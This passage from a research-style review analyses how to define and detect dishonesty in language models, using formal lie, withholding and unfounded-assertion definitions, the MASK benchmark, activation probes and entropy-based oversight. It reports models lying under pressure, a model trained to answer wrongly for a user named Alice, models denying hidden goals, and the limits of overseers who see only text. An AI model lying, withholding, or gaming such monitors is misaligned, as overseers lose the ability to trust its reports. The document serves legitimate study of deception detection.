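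This knowledge is "hidden" only relative to certain ways of reading the output. Gekhman and colleagues define it as knowledge that an internal score captures better than any external one. But if exact output probabilities identify the prompt, an external score with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the prompt, run the model again and reproduce the internal score. Their evidence therefore shows that the probe beat the external scores they tried. Part of the probe's advantage may come from training, since it learned from about 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores used no labels.

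### How much do activations add to the output?

Li and colleagues compare the two sources more evenly by training a predictor on both. They ask how much activations help detect a model's errors when the detector already makes good use of the output. Their baseline uses the answer itself, its form, its text, the probabilities and agreement among repeated samples, and the prompt. They then add the score from a linear classifier on the activations and measure the change in AUROC on held-out data.

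They used two cybersecurity tasks, one testing recall and the other multiple choice. In the recall task, the model had to supply the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. The table shows their main results for recall and, for multiple choice, the results from the version whose baseline included both the chosen option and the full response.

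| Task and model | Output baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The main gains are about 0.004 for recall and 0.039 for multiple choice. Reading Qwen's activations on the recall task differently, by turning each catalogue number into a separate statement, raised its gain from 0.0016 to 0.0043. Activations alone detected errors better in recall than in multiple choice, but they added less to the output baseline in recall because that baseline was already close to perfect. Each of the four gains in the table closes about 14% to 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

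The gain also depends on how well the baseline uses the output. Llama usually explained its choice. When the baseline included only the chosen option, the activations seemed to add 0.0596. Including the full response reduced this to 0.0387, because some of the apparently internal information was already in the text.

Adding the activations can make a trained predictor worse, although it cannot worsen the best possible one. With one method of fitting the classifier, adding Qwen's activations lowered the AUROC for recall by 0.0013, though the confidence interval included zero. The recall results may also be partly due to memorised catalogue numbers, since the same number could appear in both the training and test data. For Qwen, the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, and Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how well the detectors would work on unseen numbers.

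## Which verdicts about honesty depend on the clustering?

Evaluators often ask what a network knows to judge whether its answers are honest. At point 8 of the example, the network outputs "p" although the customer has not paid. Under C, its local state doesn't settle whether the customer has paid, so the answer is a guess. Under F, its local state settles that the customer has not paid, so the same answer contradicts what the network knows. At points 1 and 2, the answer contradicts what the network knows under both partitions.

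### Lies, unfounded claims and withholding

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define honest and dishonest acts by what an agent believes, intends and communicates:

- An agent *lies* about s if it communicates s, believes that s is false, and intends the hearer to believe s.
- It *bullshits* about s, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, if it communicates s while believing neither s nor its negation. An example is a consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without the expertise to judge them.
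- It *withholds* s if it believes s, does not communicate it, and intends the hearer not to believe it.
- It is *sincere* about s if it communicates s and believes it.

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) uses a similar division, in which a truthful speaker believes the statement, a lying speaker believes its negation, and a bluffing speaker is uncertain. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out intention. In *Truth, Lies and BS*, Caminada states the conditions for lying and bullshit in terms of knowledge instead of belief, so the conditions apply directly to partitions.

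In the table below, s is the network's output, either "p" or "not p", and "unfounded assertion" replaces "bullshit". The table leaves out intention, which partitions do not represent.

| Verdict | Output | Network's knowledge | After splitting cells | After merging cells with the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | s | knows s | stays | can become unfounded |
| Lie | s | knows not s | stays | can become unfounded |
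| Unfounded assertion | s | ignorant whether s | can become sincere or a lie | stays |
| Withholding | "I don't know" | knows whether p | stays | can become honest |
| Honest "I don't know" | "I don't know" | ignorant whether p | can become withholding | stays |

These entries follow from the theorem about ground facts, because changing the partition does not affect the output. Verdicts that require knowledge still hold after splitting, and verdicts that require ignorance still hold after merging. Changing the partition cannot turn a lie into a sincere assertion, because these definitions make every lie false and every sincere assertion true.

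"I don't know" is also a statement about the network's own knowledge. An agent with a partition always knows whether it is ignorant, so this statement can be sincere or a lie, but never unfounded. A network that withholds p by claiming ignorance is therefore also lying about what it knows. At point 4, for example, "I don't know" is true under C but a lie under F. Sakama and colleagues prove a matching result for belief, that an agent can lie about its own beliefs but cannot bullshit about them.

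Some dishonest acts require the speaker to know one thing and not know another. In Sakama and colleagues' example of a *half-truth*, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. He expects her to infer that his income is secure, and does not mention that his employer is almost bankrupt. Their definition requires John to believe that his income is not secure, and not to believe that Mary already thinks it is. If we replace belief with knowledge, John's statement could stop being a half-truth in two ways. Splitting his states could let him know that Mary already thinks his income is secure, and merging them could remove his knowledge that it is not.

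### The verdicts at the ten points

| Points | p | Output | Under C | Under F | Every point alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | true | "not p" | lie | lie | lie |
| 3 | true | "p" | sincere | sincere | sincere |
| 4, 5 | true | "I don't know" | honest | withholding | withholding |
| 6 | true | "p" | unfounded | unfounded | sincere |
| 7 | false | "p" | unfounded | unfounded | lie |
| 8 | false | "p" | unfounded | lie | lie |
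| 9 | false | "I don't know" | honest | withholding | withholding |
| 10 | false | "not p" | sincere | sincere | sincere |

The lie at point 1 is a lie in every column, because no split can remove the network's knowledge of p there. The changes from C to F occur where the network gains knowledge. At point 8 the unfounded claim becomes a lie, and at point 4 "I don't know" becomes withholding. The network is still ignorant at point 7, so its claim there stays unfounded.

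### Three rules for an honest network

An evaluator could require a network to follow any of these rules:

- *The assertion rule*: assert only what you know. Lies and unfounded assertions both break it.
- *The lying rule*: never assert what you know to be false.
- *The withholding rule*: never claim ignorance of what you know.

Sakama and colleagues note that lies break the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxim against saying what you believe to be false, bullshit breaks his maxim against saying things without adequate evidence, and withholding breaks his maxim to be as informative as the conversation requires.

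The table shows the number of points at which the network breaks each rule. For the first two rules, only the seven outputs of "p" or "not p" count as assertions.

| Rule | Output only | C | F | Every point alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you know | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Never assert what you know to be false | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Never claim ignorance of what you know | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

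Refining the partition can only remove violations of the assertion rule and can only add violations of the other two rules. The assertion rule is a positive formula ("if the output is 'p', the network knows p", and likewise for "not p"), so a network that follows it under a coarse partition also follows it under every finer one. An evaluator can therefore verify the rule on a coarse clustering of the full set of points.

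The lying and withholding rules require the network not to know something, and splitting cells can add that knowledge. The network never breaks the withholding rule under C, but all three of its "I don't know" answers break it under F. A network may therefore appear to follow these rules under a coarse clustering only because the clustering discards what the network knows. For example, this network would pass both rules if its cells were determined by the output alone.

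If an evaluator finds a lie or a case of withholding on a coarse clustering, that finding holds under every refinement. A violation of the assertion rule may disappear under refinement, since the unfounded claim at point 6 becomes sincere once point 6 has its own cell.

One can verify the lying rule indirectly on a coarse partition C by checking the assertion rule. Anything the network knows is true, so if it asserts only what it knows under C, it never asserts what it knows to be false, either under C or under any refinement of C. But the assertion rule is much stricter, and a network that never lies could still fail it by guessing.

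The withholding rule has no similar shortcut. To show that an "I don't know" is honest under every partition, the evaluator needs a witness pair that no partition can split, such as two situations with the same prompt where the customer has paid in only one. Without the withholding rule, a network could pass by always outputting "I don't know", since that follows the other two rules under every partition.

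### When every false answer counts as a lie

If every point has its own cell, the network knows every fact at every point. Every false answer is then a lie and every true answer is sincere, so honesty in answering is the same as accuracy. Every "I don't know" is withholding. The assertion rule and the lying rule both become "never assert a falsehood", which is why the network breaks each of them four times in the last column.

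The four violations are the false answers at 1, 2, 7 and 8. Under any partition, these false answers limit the other counts:

1. Every lie is a false answer, because the network can know "not s" only if s is false.
2. Every false answer breaks the assertion rule, because the network cannot know a false statement.

So the number of lies is at most the number of false answers, which is at most the number of violations of the assertion rule. In the example, these numbers are 2, 4 and 5 under C and 3, 4 and 5 under F. The number of violations minus the number of lies is the number of unfounded assertions, which include every false answer that is not a lie.

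Van Ditmarsch describes the same collapse for an observer outside the model who makes announcements to the agents in it. The model doesn't include the observer's beliefs, so a lying announcement is the same as a false one.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They ask a language model about a claim three times in a neutral way, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also ask under pressure, for example in a scenario where the truth would be inconvenient. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and measure accuracy by whether the belief is true. Among 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). An evaluator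 who counted every false answer as a lie could not have separated these two trends.

The benchmark scores models on something close to the lying rule alone. Ren and colleagues do not count a false statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief, and they do not count evasions as lies either. A model could get a perfect honesty score by guessing whenever it had no belief and evading whenever it did.

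Other definitions require only that the speaker not believe the statement. According to *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Ward and others define deception as intentionally communicating something false that the speaker does not believe to be true. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns a similar idea into an algorithm that reports deception if the speaker intends to influence the hearer, the hearer believes the statement, the speaker does not believe it, and the statement is false.

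If the condition on the speaker uses knowledge instead of belief, every false statement meets it, because no agent knows a false statement. All four false answers in the example therefore meet it under every partition. The verdict is then independent of the clustering, but only because it doesn't depend on what the network knows.

### Why states with different outputs should stay apart

In both C and F, all points in a cell have the same output. Any partition used to judge honesty should meet this condition. For example, the network answers correctly at points 3 and 10, with "p" where the customer has paid and "not p" where the customer has not. If an analyst merged these points, the cell would be mixed and both of the network's answers would count as unfounded, even though its answers distinguish the two cases.

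Sakama and colleagues also take this condition as an axiom, in two parts. If an agent communicates s, it believes that it does, and if it does not communicate s, it believes that it does not. They use the first part to prove that an agent that lies believes it is lying. For an agent with a partition, the two parts together mean that its output is the same throughout each cell. If an analyst merged {1,2} with {3}, the network would know p at all three points but output "not p" at 1 and 2 and "p" at 3, so at point 1 it would be lying without knowing it. Under Cohen and colleagues' construction, such a merge would remove the statements "the output is 'p'" and "the output is 'not p'", leaving the assertion rule and the lying rule without a truth value.

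Partition Q fails the condition because its cells {1,7} and {2,3} each contain points with different outputs, one "p" and the other "not p". Under Q, the answer at 1 therefore counts as unfounded, although it is a lie under C. The analyst can repair Q by taking its common refinement with the partition by output. This separates 1 from 7, so the network knows at 1 that p is true and at 7 that p is false, and both answers count as lies.

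A drawback of the repair is that it makes the output evidence about p. In the repaired Q, only the output separates 1 from 7, so the network counts as knowing the truth at both points *because* it gives a wrong answer at each. An analyst who finds a lie should therefore check whether it depends on such a split. The output label should also record only the kind of answer, such as "p" or "I don't know". If it recorded the exact wording, nearly every point could get its own cell, and honesty would again amount to accuracy.

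### Beliefs can be false

Van Ditmarsch and Sakama and colleagues define lying by belief, and beliefs can be false. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, gives the example of an estate agent who sincerely but wrongly believes that a flat has just been renovated. If the agent tells a customer so, this is a mistake, not a lie. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, classify statements accordingly:

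| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

Their example of an *erroneous lie* comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo's interrogators ask where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is with his family and names the cemetery to mislead them, but Ramon has gone there. If lying requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, Pablo's answer cannot be a lie, because it is true. If his information does not settle where Ramon is, his answer would count as an unfounded assertion.

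A partition can also make an honest mistake count as a lie. Suppose that at points 1 and 2 the network misclassifies a certain kind of receipt as a refund, and so outputs "not p". Its local state occurs only when the customer has paid, so the network knows p in the external sense and its answer counts as a lie. We would call a bookkeeper who misread the receipt in the same way mistaken rather than dishonest.

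Threshold knowledge, which can be false, can serve as a substitute for belief. With the earlier threshold of 60%, the network believes "not p" at points 6, 7 and 8 under C. Its output "p" is therefore a lie at all three, and an erroneous lie at 6. Under F the network loses this belief at 6 and 7, so the lies there become unfounded assertions. In total there are 5 lies under C, 3 under F and 4 when every point has its own cell. An evaluator who switches from knowledge to belief can recognise erroneous lies, but can no longer assume that a lie found on a coarse clustering will still be a lie on a finer one.

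Researchers can also infer belief from evidence outside the partition. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, say that a model believes a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model would contradict the statement under some pressure or incentive, but asserts it when the researchers remove that pressure.
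- The model performs well on training data in a way that requires it to have absorbed the statement.

They call an assertion a *knowing falsehood* if the model believes it is false, even if it is true, so their definition covers erroneous lies.

Evidence from another context can mislead if that context changes the belief. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. They found it hard to make Gemini give up this identity, although it almost always dropped the characters assigned by the MASK scenarios when told to stop role-playing. They conclude that the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. Partitions cannot represent such a change. If every point in the analysis involves Gemini, then under every partition the model knows that it is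 Gemini and "I am Qwen" is a lie.

### Intent

The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement. Heidenreich rejects a definition by Caminada that mentions neither a hearer nor an intention, and finds that one by Sakama and others meets all the philosophical conditions in his review. Some definitions of AI deception also require such an intention, including the one in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

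A partition describes what information a state carries, not what the network is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues discuss two cases where that aim is unclear. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who assures the President that all documents are secure, despite a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and voice, as a novelist would, so the model may have been writing fiction with no wish to mislead anyone. In the other case, researchers trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It could be producing a learned response without any aim concerning what Alice believes. To find out, an evaluator would need to change the model's information about its listener and see whether its answers change, because regrouping the existing points cannot show this.

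Ren and colleagues write scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking intent in each case. Hollinsworth and colleagues drop intent and look only for knowing falsehoods. *The Secret Agenda* also leaves the model's beliefs out of its own definition and focuses on observable behaviour that could mislead. Such definitions are easier to apply, but they cover different acts. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, one can deceive without lying, for instance by leaving something out or by feinting in sport.

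Adding intent to the conditions does not change the verdicts in the table, provided that the evidence for intent is independent of the clustering. Splitting a cluster then preserves the knowledge that a lie requires and does not affect the intention, so a lie is still classified as a lie. If the analyst also infers the intention from clustered activations, splitting may change that verdict.

Given both objections, "the network's answer contradicts information in its local state" is a more accurate description of point 1 than "the network lied". Even if that description is true, the network may not have used the information.

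### What an overseer who sees only text can establish

The auditor in the example has the full list of points but sees only the output. When the output is "not p", the auditor cannot tell the lies at points 1 and 2 from the sincere answer at point 10 under either partition. When the output is "p", the auditor can rule out a lie under C but not under F, because the answer at point 8 is a lie under F.

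An overseer who can also check whether the customer has paid can count the four false answers. By the limits above, the network therefore tells at most four lies and breaks the assertion rule at least four times, whatever the partition. But the overseer cannot tell which false answers are lies. At points 7 and 8 the output is "p" and the customer has not paid, yet under F the answer is unfounded at 7 and a lie at 8. Hollinsworth and colleagues give a real case in which two models deny having the same hidden goal in identical text. The denial is a lie from the model that has the goal and honest from the other. Computer scientists who design languages for software agents have long faced this problem. Icard and colleagues recall that one standard required agents to believe what they assert, and that critics objected because nobody outside the agent could verify this.

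Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove two results about these limits. Their definition of *epistemic honesty* requires a model to answer correctly when a question has a verifiable answer and to abstain when it does not, each with probability at least 1 − ε. Their example is a question about the findings of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. In one possible world the study exists, and in another neither the study nor the researcher does. If the model's response depends only on the question, the model is equally likely to give any particular response in both worlds. To be epistemically honest, it would have to give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. This is impossible if ε is below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

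This result limits accuracy more than honesty as the three rules define it. The model has the same local state in both worlds, so it doesn't know whether the study exists, and "I don't know" would be an honest answer in either. Mason and Anand count that answer as a failure in the world where the study exists.

Their other result concerns training and allows the model to consult documents that differ between the worlds. A supervisor rewards the model's responses but can do only a limited amount of checking. If a plausible claim would take too much checking in either world, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward whether or not the claim is true. Mason and Anand conclude that the model cannot learn to make the claim in one world and abstain in the other. These rewards cannot teach the difference, but the conclusion seems too strong. A model could learn from questions that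 are easy to check that it should abstain when its documents do not support an answer, and then apply this to questions the supervisor cannot check.

Adding more judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passes on. Mason and Anand prove that each judge's observations are then a function of the previous judge's. Each judge's partition is therefore a coarsening of the previous judge's, so later judges cannot know any ground fact that the first did not. The proof does not cover a judge who goes back to the original response or sees something besides the text.

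They therefore propose giving the overseer more information, in particular the *entropy* of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. Recording entropy alongside the text refines the overseer's partition. They tested this on four small models with 200 questions, half of which had no correct answer, such as questions about invented people. Entropy distinguished correct answers from fabrications with an AUC of 0.757, while no text feature did better than 0.70. When an overseer could verify 30% of the answers, choosing them by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, while choosing them by length raised it to 87.6%.

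The models' stated confidence had AUCs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they were fabricating. An overseer who knew about this pattern could learn something from the text, since reversing the ranking turns an AUC of 0.28 into 0.72. Mason and Anand instead take the low AUCs as a sign that text cannot carry the information an overseer needs. Their results don't rule out learning from the text in this way, because they concern responses with identical text.

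Entropy also fails on some questions. The models produced invented citations with lower entropy than real ones, so a judge who treated high entropy as a warning would have flagged the real citations first. Checking whether each cited source existed, and using entropy for everything else, raised accuracy at the 30% level to 91.8%. Mason and Anand expect entropy to be hard to fake under standard training, but leave open whether a developer could train a model so that its entropy no longer tracks correctness.
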